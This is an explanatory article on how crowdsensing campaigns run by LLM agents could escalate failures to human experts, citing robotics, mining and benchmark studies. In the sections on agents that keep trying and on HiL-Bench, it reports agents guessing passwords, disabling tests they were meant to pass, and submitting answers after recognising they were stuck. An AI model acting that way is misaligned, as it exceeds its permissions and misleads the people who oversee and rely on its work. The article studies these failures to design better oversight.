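# Human escalation when LLM agent workers fail in crowdsensing campaigns

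## What is an AI-run crowdsensing campaign?

Crowdsensing uses many distributed people, devices and robots to collect data about the physical or social world. A campaign might track river levels, street noise or traffic. It usually splits the job into microtasks, such as photographing one river gauge, and assigns each to one worker. Since 2024 researchers have proposed campaigns in which most of the workers are software agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When an agent fails, people would first advise it remotely and then, if that is not enough, do the task themselves. No published experiment appears to have tested this arrangement in a crowdsensing campaign, so most of the evidence on whether it would work comes from other systems in which people back up AI agents.

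### Campaigns run by people

CrowdWater, a citizen-science project at the University of Zurich, collects observations of streams and soils in the hope of improving drought and flood forecasts. Its method for water levels needs no equipment on site. A volunteer photographs a stream and overlays a picture of a measuring staff, with the current waterline at class zero on a ten-class scale. Later visitors compare the stream with that first photo, pick the class that fits best and upload a new photo. *The CrowdWater game*, a 2019 paper on the project, describes how these visits produce a record of relative water levels. On 3 March 2026, Science Pavilion UZH, a University of Zurich site, listed 65,719 contributions from 89 countries and 11,517 sites.

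Some of those readings are bound to be wrong, so the project has more volunteers check the reported water levels in an online game. A flood app tested in Frederikssund, Denmark, also relies on photographs. Its users enter the water level in centimetres and attach a picture to validate the number, according to *Hands-On Experience of Crowdsourcing for Flood Risks*. In both projects, a second person can check the evidence and dispute the reading.

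In *Autonomous Crowdsensing*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe four stages in campaigns like these, with people doing most of the work at each: task design, assignment, execution and evaluation. CrowdWater handles assignment loosely, letting volunteers choose their own streams. Other campaigns pay taxi drivers or commuters to collect data and plan a route for each of them, which makes assignment a hard problem.

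### Why hand the work to agents?

An LLM on its own takes a prompt and returns a response. An LLM agent runs the model in a loop. *SenseAgent* (2026), a paper on motion sensors, explains that an agent can split up a task, call outside tools, observe the results and change its later decisions accordingly. In a crowdsensing campaign, the tool might be a web search, an image-labelling program or the controls of a drone.

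Wu and colleagues give three main reasons for wanting such agents. Large campaigns require a lot of human labour. Platforms respond slowly to requests for data because they depend on people who have limited time and may lose interest. Many tasks also require knowledge or skill that most potential participants lack. Agents could take over much of the labour and coach unskilled people through the remaining tasks.

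These complaints are reasonable, but the paper gives no measurements for them, and they don't apply equally to every campaign. CrowdWater avoided the skill problem without AI by designing a task in which people only have to compare two pictures. The case for agents looks stronger where speed matters, as in a flood, or where a campaign needs thousands of decisions about who goes where.

There are also reasons to doubt that agents can simply replace people. Wu and colleagues concede that humans may still have to do many sensing tasks where devices are scarce or cannot reach, and that biases in LLMs undermine trust in their output. *SenseAgent* describes raw motion-sensor data as noisy and very different from language, so an agent needs specialised tools and checks to interpret it. A 2026 position paper, *From Crowdsourcing to Crowd-LLM-Sourcing and LLM-Sourcing*, argues that researchers should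 draw on the extensive research on managing human crowds, but warns that LLM workers differ fundamentally from human ones. Crowd projects often ask several people the same question and trust the majority answer, but copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

### The conversational crowdsensing proposal

*Conversational Crowdsensing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) contains the fullest design for an agent-run campaign. It first came out that February, and a journal version followed in *IEEE Transactions on Computational Social Systems* in October. The name refers to its plan for people and agents to coordinate by talking to each other in ordinary language.

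The design divides participants into human, AI and robot communities. The human community contains requesters, who want the data; schedulers, who set goals and budgets; and two kinds of worker. Proficient workers are specialists who deal with problems the AI cannot solve. Amateur workers have no special skill and complete microtasks with an agent's help. The AI community consists of LLM agents in eight roles. Each robot in the robot community has an AI worker that directs it, so robots cooperate through their agents. Zhu and colleagues expect a workforce of roughly 80% software, 15% robots and 5% humans, but no campaign has produced those shares.

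A campaign then runs through three phases. Suppose a city wants to measure water levels along a river after a storm. In the requesting phase, an official explains the need to an AI designer, which drafts microtasks. AI workers try out the drafts in a simulation, AI critics comment on the results, and the designer revises the drafts before going back to the official. In the scheduling phase, a human scheduler gives an AI strategist the goals and budget, and the strategist decides which worker should do which microtask. This problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly, so the strategist uses optimisation software to look for a good plan. AI workers and critics rehearse this plan too.

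The real data comes in during the executing phase, which is also when failures start to matter. Four of the eight roles do the work relevant to these failures.

| Role | What it does | Exchanges messages with |
|---|---|---|
| AI manager | Distributes microtasks, collects the results and controls their quality | Humans and agents |
| AI worker | Carries out microtasks, online or by directing a robot | Agents |
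| AI supervisor | Watches AI workers, detects problems, discusses solutions with a human and sends guidance back | Humans and agents |
| AI assistant | Turns a microtask into detailed steps and guides a human through them | Humans and agents |

The campaign stays in autonomous mode, with AI workers and robots doing the microtasks, unless the AI supervisor detects a problem. The supervisor then consults a proficient worker remotely (parallel mode). If the problem persists, humans do the task themselves or go to the site (emergency mode).

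Two details of this arrangement are less settled than the table suggests. First, in the published list of steps, the AI worker never talks to a human, so an expert's advice reaches it only through the AI supervisor. Elsewhere in the same paper, however, a robot can seek an expert's help through its own AI worker, or the expert can take over the robot directly. Second, the AI manager checks finished results, but the list contains no step in which it passes a bad result to the AI supervisor or to a person. An AI worker that visibly gets stuck therefore has a route to human help, but there may be none when a worker confidently submits a wrong water level.

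Zhu and colleagues sketch how the design might serve disaster prediction, personal health monitoring and mining. They report no experiment with it.

### Where the idea came from

The design grew out of "parallel intelligence", a research programme led by Fei-Yue Wang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a co-author of the conversational crowdsensing paper. Its central idea, which Wang set out in 2004, is to run one or more artificial systems in software alongside a real one. For example, engineers build a model of a city's traffic, test different policies on it, apply the best one to the real streets, and use the differences between model and reality to correct both. Conversational crowdsensing similarly has AI workers rehearse a microtask in simulation before anyone attempts it outdoors.

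Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel intelligence in three decades*, trace part of the history to "human flesh search", a practice on the Chinese internet in which many users worked together to track down information. It first drew wide attention in 2001, and they treat it as a forerunner of crowdsourcing. Their review also describes the three operating modes in a general industrial form, and the division of labour that Zhu and colleagues adopted between digital, robotic and "biological" workers, in which the biological workers hold the highest authority.

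The review also lists working applications, including traffic control in Qingdao and autonomous haulage at the Baorixile open-pit mine. The people who developed the theory wrote the review, and it does not isolate how much calling in human experts contributed to these successes. The applications make it plausible that a simulation can help run a complex system, but they provide little evidence about whether an LLM agent can recognise that it is failing and get useful help.

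*Autonomous Crowdsensing*, the paper that set out the reasons for using agents, links the general theory to the 2024 design. It reports on a workshop that Wang's circle held on automating every stage of a campaign, and it shares several authors with the later proposal. It has humans "primarily handle unexpected situations or complex problems". Wu and colleagues did not say who would notice an unexpected situation or how a human would find out about it. The AI supervisor, introduced a month later, answered both questions.

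### What researchers have built since

The LLM systems that followed mostly automate planning. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSense*, built one for campaigns that pay drivers and other travellers to collect data along their routes. The workers are people, and the agents only decide where they should go. A conventional planning program makes a first plan. A "solver" agent then edits it a little at a time, an "eval" agent scores each version and suggests changes, and a "memory" agent stores the edits that helped most. The score for a set of collected data $D$ is

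$$J(D) = \alpha E(D) + (1-\alpha)\log_2 Q(D),$$

where $E$ measures how evenly the data covers the city and the day, $Q$ is the amount of data, and $\alpha$ is normally 0.5. Because of the logarithm, doubling the data adds only half a point if the evenness stays the same, which stops the planner from piling up readings in a few busy districts.

The tests used recorded trips by Beijing taxis and by ride-hailing drivers in Southeast Asia, so no one collected data in the field. On the Beijing data, Guo and colleagues disturbed the plans in seven ways: a changed budget, a blocked area, a new priority area, an extra stop for some workers, workers dropping out, new workers joining, and bad weather. The system succeeded in at least 90% of runs for every disturbance and problem size. Losing workers lowered the score by about 1%. Bad weather lowered it by 28.5% on small problems and 44.3% on large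 ones, because slower workers reach fewer places even when the agents reroute them well.

A separate comparison, without disturbances, is more directly relevant to agents that fail. On the largest Beijing problems, GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, produced a valid improvement to the plan in only 30% of trials when it worked alone. It often failed because it exceeded the budget. AgentSense succeeded in 95% of trials. Newer models would probably overspend less, but the result still gives some support for having one agent check another, at least when the check is arithmetic. Verifying that a photo shows the right river gauge is harder, and AgentSense offers no evidence on that.

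If AgentSense finds no valid plan within ten rounds, the run counts as a failure and no human planner receives the problem. Ten urban-sensing experts took part in the study, but their job was to rate the system's explanations.

*Language-Grounded Multi-Agent Planning for Personalized and Fair Participatory Urban Sensing* (Guo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, goes further in replacing people with models of people. It represents each driver by an LLM agent with its own profile and preferences. The agents accept or decline a task and propose routes, and a coordinating agent then negotiates with the pair whose routes overlap most. On the largest Beijing problems, the routes matched the drivers' preferences much better than those of the best conventional planner (0.898 against 0.628 on the paper's scale), with slightly better coverage. But the profiles were simulated,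 and no real driver judged a route. If two agents cannot agree, the coordinator moves on to the next pair without asking the drivers.

*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) describes a drone swarm on a search or monitoring mission. If one drone loses its connection, the others may divide up its work. This is a sensible response to a broken radio, but it is less promising if the drone failed because its model misinterpreted the task, since the other drones probably run the same model.

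Two years after the proposal, no LLM crowdsensing system published in 2025 or 2026 appears to include a human fallback. The nearest working example comes from robotics. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) describes a trash-collecting robot that follows plans written by an LLM. Without help, the robot may keep repeating the same action when it drops an object and can't find it. When a detection or grasp fails in the new system, the LLM asks a remote operator for help. The operator fixes the problem and reports the outcome, and the LLM resumes planning. In a real-world trial, the robot got further with this help than it did alone. The trial was a case study of one kind of task, very different from a city-wide campaign, but it included the full sequence that Zhu and colleagues had only described: a failure, a call to a human, and a return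 to work.

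## What do the autonomous, parallel and emergency modes do?

Zhu and colleagues always put their three modes in the same order: autonomous work, then remote help (parallel mode), then people doing the task or going to the site (emergency mode). However, the details vary between passages. Parallel mode sometimes means giving advice and sometimes taking the controls. Emergency mode relies on an untrained helper in one passage and a team of specialists in another. Anyone who builds such a system will have to choose between these versions, because they differ in cost, risk and the people they need.

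### A flood gauge, message by message

Suppose a river is in flood, and the city wants to know the water level at a certain bridge every hour. A staff gauge, which is a large upright ruler, stands in the water next to one of the bridge's piers. Each hour's microtask is to photograph the gauge and report the level.

In autonomous mode, the AI manager sends this microtask to an AI worker. The AI worker directs a drone to the bridge, reads the level from the drone's photo and returns the number to the AI manager. No human takes part. This mode also covers work that needs no robot, such as collecting information online or labelling images.

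An AI supervisor monitors the AI worker's behaviour throughout. At 3 p.m. the photo shows only a brown smear where the scale should be, and two more attempts turn out no better. Suppose the supervisor detects the problem, which is harder than it sounds. It then activates parallel mode, and the messages go as follows:

1. The AI supervisor contacts a proficient worker, here a hydrologist, explains the problem and offers some possible solutions. The drone could fly lower, approach from the other bank or wait for the rain to ease.
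2. The hydrologist and the supervisor discuss the options. The hydrologist looks at the photos, suspects that spray from the pier is hitting the lens, and suggests staying further back and zooming in.
3. The supervisor sends the AI worker instructions based on this advice.
4. The AI worker repositions the drone, takes a new photo and reports the level to the AI manager.

If the new photos are unreadable too, the system enters emergency mode. An AI assistant then turns the microtask into detailed steps for a particular person, such as a resident who lives near the bridge and has a phone. The assistant guides the resident through the steps one at a time, monitors their work, and sends the result to the AI manager. In their earlier paper on autonomous crowdsensing, Wu and colleagues expected software to also configure and calibrate an amateur's device, so the resident would not need to know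 about camera settings.

The AI manager gives microtasks to AI assistants, but the AI supervisor has the information that the expert's advice has failed, and no published step passes it to the manager. An engineer could easily add the missing message, but deciding what to put in it is harder. Zhu and colleagues have the assistant write its instructions from the microtask description and the worker's characteristics. If the description names the wrong pier, the resident will go to the same wrong place as the drone, unless the assistant also receives a record of the earlier failure.

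The design also sets no confidence level below which the supervisor must call an expert, no limit on how many times the AI worker may retry first, and no deadline for giving up on remote help. The lack of a deadline could be serious in a flood, when a correct reading for 3 p.m. may be of little use by the evening.

### Two versions of each fallback

The message sequence above comes from the part of the paper on executing a campaign. Other parts describe the fallbacks differently. In one passage, Zhu and colleagues use "parallel mode" to mean an expert taking control of a robot remotely. In their introduction, emergency mode sends experts to deal with the situation directly. In their disaster-prediction application, human experts or emergency teams intervene at the site.

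For the flood gauge, the four versions would work out roughly like this:

| Version | Person needed | Main cost | Main safety concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel mode as advice | Someone who understands the problem, such as a hydrologist | A short consultation | The agent may misapply the advice |
| Parallel mode as takeover | Someone who can operate the machine, such as a drone pilot | The pilot's time until the task is done, plus a live video link | The link may fail in mid-flight |
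| Emergency mode with a guided amateur | Almost anyone nearby with a phone | A short trip | An untrained person goes near floodwater |
| Emergency mode with dispatched experts | A trained team | Travel and scarce staff | The team still faces the flood, but with training and equipment |

### Advice or takeover?

Takeover is more common than advice in the paper's applications. In the health-monitoring example, when an AI diagnosis fails, a doctor takes over the decision remotely and makes the diagnosis. In the mining example, when vehicles become congested at an intersection, a remote operator takes control of some of the driverless ones. The operator also instructs AI workers to collect more data about the surroundings.

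Advice needs very little from the network. The hydrologist can work from three photos and reply in two sentences, even over a slow connection. A pilot needs continuous video with little delay, and a storm may have damaged the network that carries it. In the mining example, Zhu and colleagues list communication disruptions among the possible causes of the congestion, and such a disruption could also prevent the operator from taking over the vehicles.

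However, advice only helps if the agent can follow it. If the AI worker can't hold the drone steady in the wind, telling it where to hover won't produce a sharper photo, but a skilled pilot who takes over might get one. Advice therefore suits failures of knowledge or judgement, while takeover suits failures of control. The supervisor would need at least a rough idea of why the agent failed before it could tell which kind of expert to call.

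Takeover also uses more of the expert's time. The hydrologist is free once the AI worker has its new instructions, but the pilot has to stay until the photo is taken. In an extreme case, simulated in *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023), a fleet of remotely driven trucks needed about 0.6 operators per truck to avoid delays. A drone fleet that called for a pilot only after a failure should need far fewer operators per drone.

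Engineers in other fields distinguish between assisting a machine and taking control of it. *Driverless road-marking Machines* (2022) describes five operating modes for vehicles that paint lines on roads. In remote driving mode, the operator fully controls the vehicle and the painting equipment. In remote assistance mode, the vehicle does some of the driving or painting itself with the operator's support. The technical specification ISO/TS 23860 makes a similar distinction for ships. As *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) explains, an operator using "tactical control" influences route or speed decisions while the automation continues to control the ship. An operator who takes direct remote control overrides the automation's decisions.

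The road-marking design also has a safe halt mode, which the crowdsensing design would benefit from. The machine can enter it from any other mode when the operator intervenes or the system detects a fault or a breach of its operating limits. Zhu and colleagues don't specify what a robot should do while it waits for a human. A drone with ten minutes of battery left should probably fly back and land while the supervisor looks for a hydrologist, but none of the three modes requires this.

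A campaign could also use both kinds of help, one after the other. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes an arrangement of this kind for remotely supervised ships. When something goes wrong, the system has a predefined time window to compare several routes or manoeuvres and recommend one. If the operator approves, the ship carries it out automatically. If the operator rejects the proposal, or the system has none, the operator takes manual control. The same rule would fit the flood gauge well. The hydrologist would approve or correct the supervisor's plan, and a pilot would take over only if that failed or time ran out. This would reconcile the two accounts of parallel mode, but the crowdsensing paper contains no such rule.

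Some experimental evidence supports having more than one level of control. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) reports two experiments inspired by disaster response, one with a simulated robot and one with a real one. Operators who could switch between levels of autonomy navigated better than those restricted to a single mode, such as pure remote control. In the simulation, performance improved further when software could also initiate a switch, and the operators did better on a demanding second task. However, the experiment with the real robot showed that the operator and the switching software could come into conflict over control.

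That conflict could easily arise over a river, where a pilot might edge the drone towards the gauge while the AI worker, still running, backs it away from the bridge. Takeover therefore needs a clear rule for suspending the AI worker's control and a clear signal for returning it. Experiments by Chiou and colleagues support flexible switching for robot navigation, but they predate LLM agents and can't show whether an AI supervisor would switch at the right moments.

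### An amateur or an expert?

In the message sequence, a problem that a specialist has failed to solve goes next to a person with no special skill. This order makes sense if the obstacle is physical. The hydrologist knows how to read a gauge but can't see it clearly from an office, whereas a resident on the bridge can. The order makes much less sense if the obstacle is a lack of knowledge. If the photo is sharp but the gauge has two scales and nobody knows which is current, the resident will just send another sharp photo of the same two scales.

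Amateurs do have advantages in a city. Zhu and colleagues point out that amateurs are everywhere and have the ordinary human abilities to recognise things, reason and operate devices. Someone who lives two streets away could photograph the gauge long before a specialist team arrived. Sending a team for routine work, such as checking a noise sensor on a quiet street, would waste money.

Recruiting the resident is riskier during a flood, because the AI assistant would be directing an untrained person towards fast-moving water. Its instructions, written from a task description, might not account for the path along the bank being under water. The paper uses experts and emergency teams in its own disaster example, which seems right, but it gives no general rule for excluding amateurs from dangerous sites. A cautious version of the design would let the assistant recruit the resident only if a photo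 from a safe place, such as a window overlooking the river, would be good enough. Otherwise it would send a trained team or accept a missing reading.

### Getting back to autonomous mode

Once the problem is solved, the system is supposed to return to autonomous mode gradually. The disaster-prediction example describes this in the most detail. After people resolve an issue at the site, data collection stays in parallel mode under remote monitoring for a "specified duration" and then becomes autonomous again. Zhu and colleagues don't say how long this is or what would shorten or extend the monitoring.

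At the bridge, for example, the drone could resume its hourly flights at 5 p.m. while the hydrologist checks each photo. If the next few photos are readable and the reported levels match them, the hydrologist stops checking. Parallel mode would then be used both to repair a failure and to monitor an agent that appears to be working again. Monitoring also takes an expert's time, so anyone planning a campaign's staffing would have to count it.

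It is harder to define what counts as solved, because a guided amateur can supply the missing data without removing the cause of the failure. The resident's photo completes the 3 p.m. microtask, but the spray is still hitting the drone's lens, so the 4 p.m. microtask will probably fail in the same way. A team at the site could clear debris from the gauge or set up a fixed camera somewhere drier. The monitored return therefore fits emergency mode with experts much better than with amateurs. With amateurs, the system would need a separate check on whether the agent can now do the task. Without it, the system would return to autonomous mode and fail again an hour later.

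It is also unclear who decides that the return may begin. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) says that a robotic system should notify its operator when the mode of a safety-critical operation changes, and that a human must authorise a restart after an emergency stop. The crowdsensing design includes neither requirement. Automatic restart may be acceptable for a small drone above an empty stretch of river, but it would be much harder to justify for one above a crowded bridge or for a driverless mining truck.

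### Roots in driverless cars and mines

Zhu and colleagues cite two papers from 2023 for the modes, one about crowdsensing for transport and the other about "knowledge factories". The idea of changing the level of automation is older. Fei-Yue Wang's research programme applied parallel intelligence to cars and called it "parallel driving". *Emphasizing the auto in automobile* (2017), a news release about that work, describes one person who takes over the steering and brakes in a traffic jam, and another who drives manually in a residential area but lets the car drive itself on the highway.

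Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Driving with Big Models and Foundation Intelligence in Cyber–Physical–Social Spaces*, describe a more elaborate version in which each vehicle has a human, a digital and a mechanical "driver". The digital driver is a program that shares data with the human and improves through simulated experiments. The mechanical driver operates the vehicle using algorithms that have matured in the digital driver, and the human decides how much autonomy it gets.

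In both accounts of parallel driving, the person decides when to switch modes. In the crowdsensing design, an AI supervisor decides. This is a bigger change than the shared vocabulary suggests, because a driver can see the traffic jam and decide to take the wheel, but the hydrologist won't know that the drone's photos are unreadable until the supervisor sends a message, so no one takes over if the supervisor misses the problem.

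The mining work adds remote takeover. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel Mining Operating Systems*, designed and built software for running open-pit mines with driverless vehicles. Its nine subsystems include separate ones for vehicle dispatch, supervision, remote takeover and the "parallel system". In Wang's theory, "parallel" refers to running an artificial system alongside a real one, not to calling a human. By 2024, Zhu and colleagues were using "parallel mode" for remote human help. This change of meaning may be one reason their definition shifts between advice and takeover, though they don't discuss it.

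### How often would people have to step in?

In their disaster-prediction example, Zhu and colleagues expect autonomous mode to account for over 80% of cases, parallel mode for under 15% and emergency mode for under 5%. No measurement supports these figures.

These percentages of cases also resemble the proposed mix of workers, which is about 80% software agents, 15% robots and 5% humans. There is no particular reason to expect a campaign with 15% robots to need remote help in 15% of cases, because the robots are supposed to do most of their work in autonomous mode. It seems likely that the same round numbers were used for both, although the paper doesn't explain where either set came from.

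The shares are guesses, but they can still be used to estimate how much human work the design would need. If a campaign needs 1,000 gauge readings and the shares are exactly at their limits, agents complete 800 readings alone, remote help rescues 150, and 50 end in emergency mode. Every emergency case goes through parallel mode first, so experts receive 200 requests for help and fail to solve a quarter of them. At ten minutes each, the requests take about 33 hours of expert time. Sending a specialist team to the 50 remaining sites for two hours each would add 100 team-hours, but if nearby residents can do the same job in half an hour each, it would add only 25 hours of amateur time. Emergency mode, though the rarest, could therefore take more human time than parallel mode or less, depending on which version the campaign adopts.

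The ten minutes are an assumption, but human involvement takes time even when nothing has gone badly wrong. In *HiLSVA* (2026), a study of an agent that produces scientific visualisations, participants averaged 9.8 minutes per task when the agent ran fully automatically and 13.5 minutes when they shared the initiative with it. They were working alongside the agent rather than stepping in after it failed, so the study indicates only loosely how much time a call for help would add.

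Mines that use remote takeover are probably the best source of real operating figures. Teng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario Engineering for Autonomous Transportation*, tested driverless trucks at two large coal mines in Inner Mongolia: Baorixile, where winter temperatures can fall to −50°C, and Haerwusu, where sand and dust fill the air. They compared a new autonomous system with an older one and with expert human drivers. At both mines, the new system needed substantially fewer takeovers than the old one. It was also more efficient than the old system, but less efficient than the human drivers.

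Teng and colleagues also report that the new system remained vulnerable to unforeseen situations, particularly in complicated places such as loading and dumping areas. Experts had to take over remotely there, which slowed transport. The finding supports the general expectation that better automation reduces the need for human help. It also suggests that an average share could mislead planners. If the difficult cases cluster in a few places, a campaign might run for days without a call and then need a pilot at every bridge on the same afternoon.

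More recent results from Chinese mines are much stronger. In *A Theoretical and Technical Framework for Roboticized Mining and Hauling*, Ge, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a demonstration in which 100 driverless trucks reached 110% of the transport efficiency of a manned system, so driverless haulage no longer has to be less efficient than manned haulage. They also report 1,000 hours of operation without a failure and a platform that can monitor 1,000 trucks. But none of these figures measures how often a person stepped in, and a truck could run for 1,000 hours without a failure partly because remote operators kept helping it.

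Australian mines have similar results and leave the same uncertainty. Mines in the Pilbara have run from a remote operations centre in Perth, and *Automation and AI Technology in Surface Mining* (2023) cites a report that Rio Tinto's operating costs fell by 13% after the company adopted autonomous haulage. The autonomous fleet outperformed the manned one by 14% on average. These numbers compare a whole automated operation with a manned one, so they don't measure how much the people in Perth contributed. The trucks also repeat a small set of jobs on roads the company controls. A crowdsensing campaign would send its agents to unfamiliar places, often in bad weather, so they could well need help more often.

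## How does the system notice that an agent is failing?

Neither fallback starts without an alarm, which can come from three sources. The AI worker can report that it is having trouble. A second agent, such as the AI supervisor, can watch the worker and spot trouble. Or a simple check outside both agents can fail, for instance because a reading is off the gauge's scale, a deadline has passed or the drone keeps repeating the same action. Zhu and colleagues rely mostly on the supervisor, and the steps they list for an AI worker don't include reporting trouble.

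Two failures at the bridge show why the source matters. In the first, spray on the lens blurs the staff gauge into a brown smear. In the second, the photo is sharp and the water stands at 3.4 metres, but the AI worker confuses two metre marks and reports 2.4. The second run looks normal because the drone flew well, the photo is clear, and 2.4 metres is a plausible level for the river.

### When the agent asks for help itself

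An agent can report its own problems if it has a tool for contacting someone and some idea of when to use it. The smear should be an easy case, since the worker has several bad photos as evidence. Self-reporting can't catch the misreading, because the worker doesn't doubt its reading. The gauge with two scales is in between. The photo is sharp, but the microtask doesn't specify which scale is current, so a good worker would notice the gap and ask instead of just picking a scale.

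*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, which Scale AI released in April 2026, tests this in-between case in software work. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 tasks that leading models could mostly solve, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries, and hid three to five "blockers" in each. About 42% of the blockers are missing information, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. For example, one task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick".

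Most blockers surface only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the blockers in the database tasks when it had only the task descriptions, compared with 61% when it also had access to the databases. Agents can call a tool named ask_human, which is answered by another language model playing the human. That model returns the missing information if the question targets a real blocker and the words "irrelevant question" if not. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never passed without the tool, so lucky guesses don't help much.

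The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, combines two quantities. Precision $P$ is the share of the agent's questions that address a real blocker, and recall $R$ is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking. Their harmonic mean is

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose a task has four blockers, and an agent asks five questions, three of which each resolve a different blocker. Then $P = 3/5$, $R = 3/4$, and Ask-F1 is $0.9/1.35$, or about 67%. An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves all four blockers with four of them has perfect recall, but its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is about 15%. Ask-F1 weights precision and recall equally. The organizers of a flood campaign might well prefer more questions and fewer missed blockers, depending on what an expert's time costs.

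The table gives the April results. A model passes a task if at least one of three attempts is correct.

| Model | Database: told everything | Database: must ask | Database: Ask-F1 | Software: told everything | Software: must ask | Software: Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
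| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

The models could do the work but mostly failed to find out what they needed to know. The pass rates overstate the problem for a simple microtask, because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. An agent with an independent 80% chance of catching each of four blockers would catch all four only 41% of the time. A gauge reading probably has at most one blocker, so recall is the better guide. On the software tasks, no model in the table had a recall above 37%.

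The model families failed in different ways. The GPT models acted on wrong beliefs without noticing a gap in what they knew, so the option to ask made little difference. Gemini asked often on the database tasks, averaging 6.6 questions per task, but many were too broad to get an answer. Claude frequently detected that something was wrong and submitted an answer anyway. In *HiL-Bench*, Scale's summary of the work, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) highlight that Claude recognised it was stuck in 45% of its "alignment" failures, meaning runs in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up. That percentage comes from only 20 database runs without the asking tool, so it amounts to nine runs. The pattern is still worrying for a campaign, because a worker could recognise in its reasoning that something was wrong and nobody would be alerted.

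Training can improve this. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good behaviour as it tries tasks. Each question that addressed a blocker added 0.3 points, each irrelevant or repeated one subtracted 0.1, and the model received a final reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. *HiL Bench*, a copy of the paper on Scale's site, reports that Ask-F1 rose from 18% to 46% on database tasks and from 4% to 21% on software tasks, while pass rates rose from 11% to 24% and from 1% to 7%. With 30 test tasks in each area, those pass-rate gains amount to only a few tasks. Training on one area also improved Ask-F1 in the other, which suggests that the model learned something general about noticing gaps.

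Newer models do far better than the April ones. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 had 79.67, Claude Fable 5.2 had 77.33 and GPT-5.4 had 9.67. These appear to be pass rates. Some of the rise may come from changes in how Scale runs the test, since Claude Opus 4.6 now has 38.33, up from 24 in the paper. But most of the improvement is probably real, and it's no longer true that the best agents hardly ever ask at the right time.

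Instructions matter too. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding tools. With better guidance on asking and an extra tool for it, OpenAI's Codex went from passing 7% of tasks to 53%, but Anthropic's Claude Code only went from 3% to 15%. Codex improved when told that it must ask, while Claude Code improved more when the instructions stopped it from inferring answers from existing code. A campaign that switched its AI workers to a different model would therefore need to retest its instructions.

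### Agents that keep trying

An agent can keep working long after it has evidence that it is stuck. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models coding tasks with an obstacle that only outside help could remove, such as a folder the agent had no permission to change. In 98.6% of runs, the agent saw enough evidence to conclude that it was stuck, after about 7.5 steps on average. It then made 39 more tool calls on average, and about a third of the runs reached the 80-step limit. A few agents guessed passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass.

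Adding a tool for escalating to a human, with instructions on when to use it, cut the share of runs that exhausted the budget from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with unsafe requests after the evidence was available from 3.89% to 0.68%. A small drawback was that in ten runs with a temporary fault, the agent escalated when a few retries would have fixed the problem. The tool also did little for models that ignored it, and Qwen3-Coder-30B used it in only about a fifth of the runs that needed it.

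This carries over fairly well to a drone that can't get a readable photo, since both agents receive repeated, visible signs of failure. Stopping early is more important for the drone because its battery would run out long before its eightieth attempt. The coding agents can detect failure more easily, because a refused command produces an explicit error message, whereas the AI worker has to judge for itself that a smear is unreadable.

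### What deployed agents do

Coding assistants provide some data on how often agents ask for help in ordinary use. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its agents, and according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. According to Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, Claude's reasons for stopping included offering a choice between approaches (35%), gathering diagnostic information (21%) and clarifying a vague request (13%). Users' reasons for interrupting included supplying missing technical context (32%) and thinking the agent was stuck or slow (17%).

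The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for newcomers, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a set of notes on the study. With experience, users seem to stop checking every step and start watching for signs of trouble.

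These figures count questions and interruptions, so they don't show how many problems both sides missed. A different study, of 20,574 coding sessions, cited in Daniel Vaughan's *Humans Are Missing from Coding Agent Research* (2026), comes closer. It found that users had to explicitly correct the agent in 91.49% of the visible episodes in which it departed from what they wanted. A programmer can make that correction because the work is on the screen, but the hydrologist depends on the AI supervisor to notice when an agent goes wrong.

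### When a second agent watches

A supervisor can read the AI worker's messages and tool calls, look at the same photos and compare the work with the microtask. In the smear case, the supervisor can see the failure from the record alone, because it contains three flights and three photos but no reading. The supervisor would catch the misread gauge only by reading it again, because the record contains a clear photo and a plausible number.

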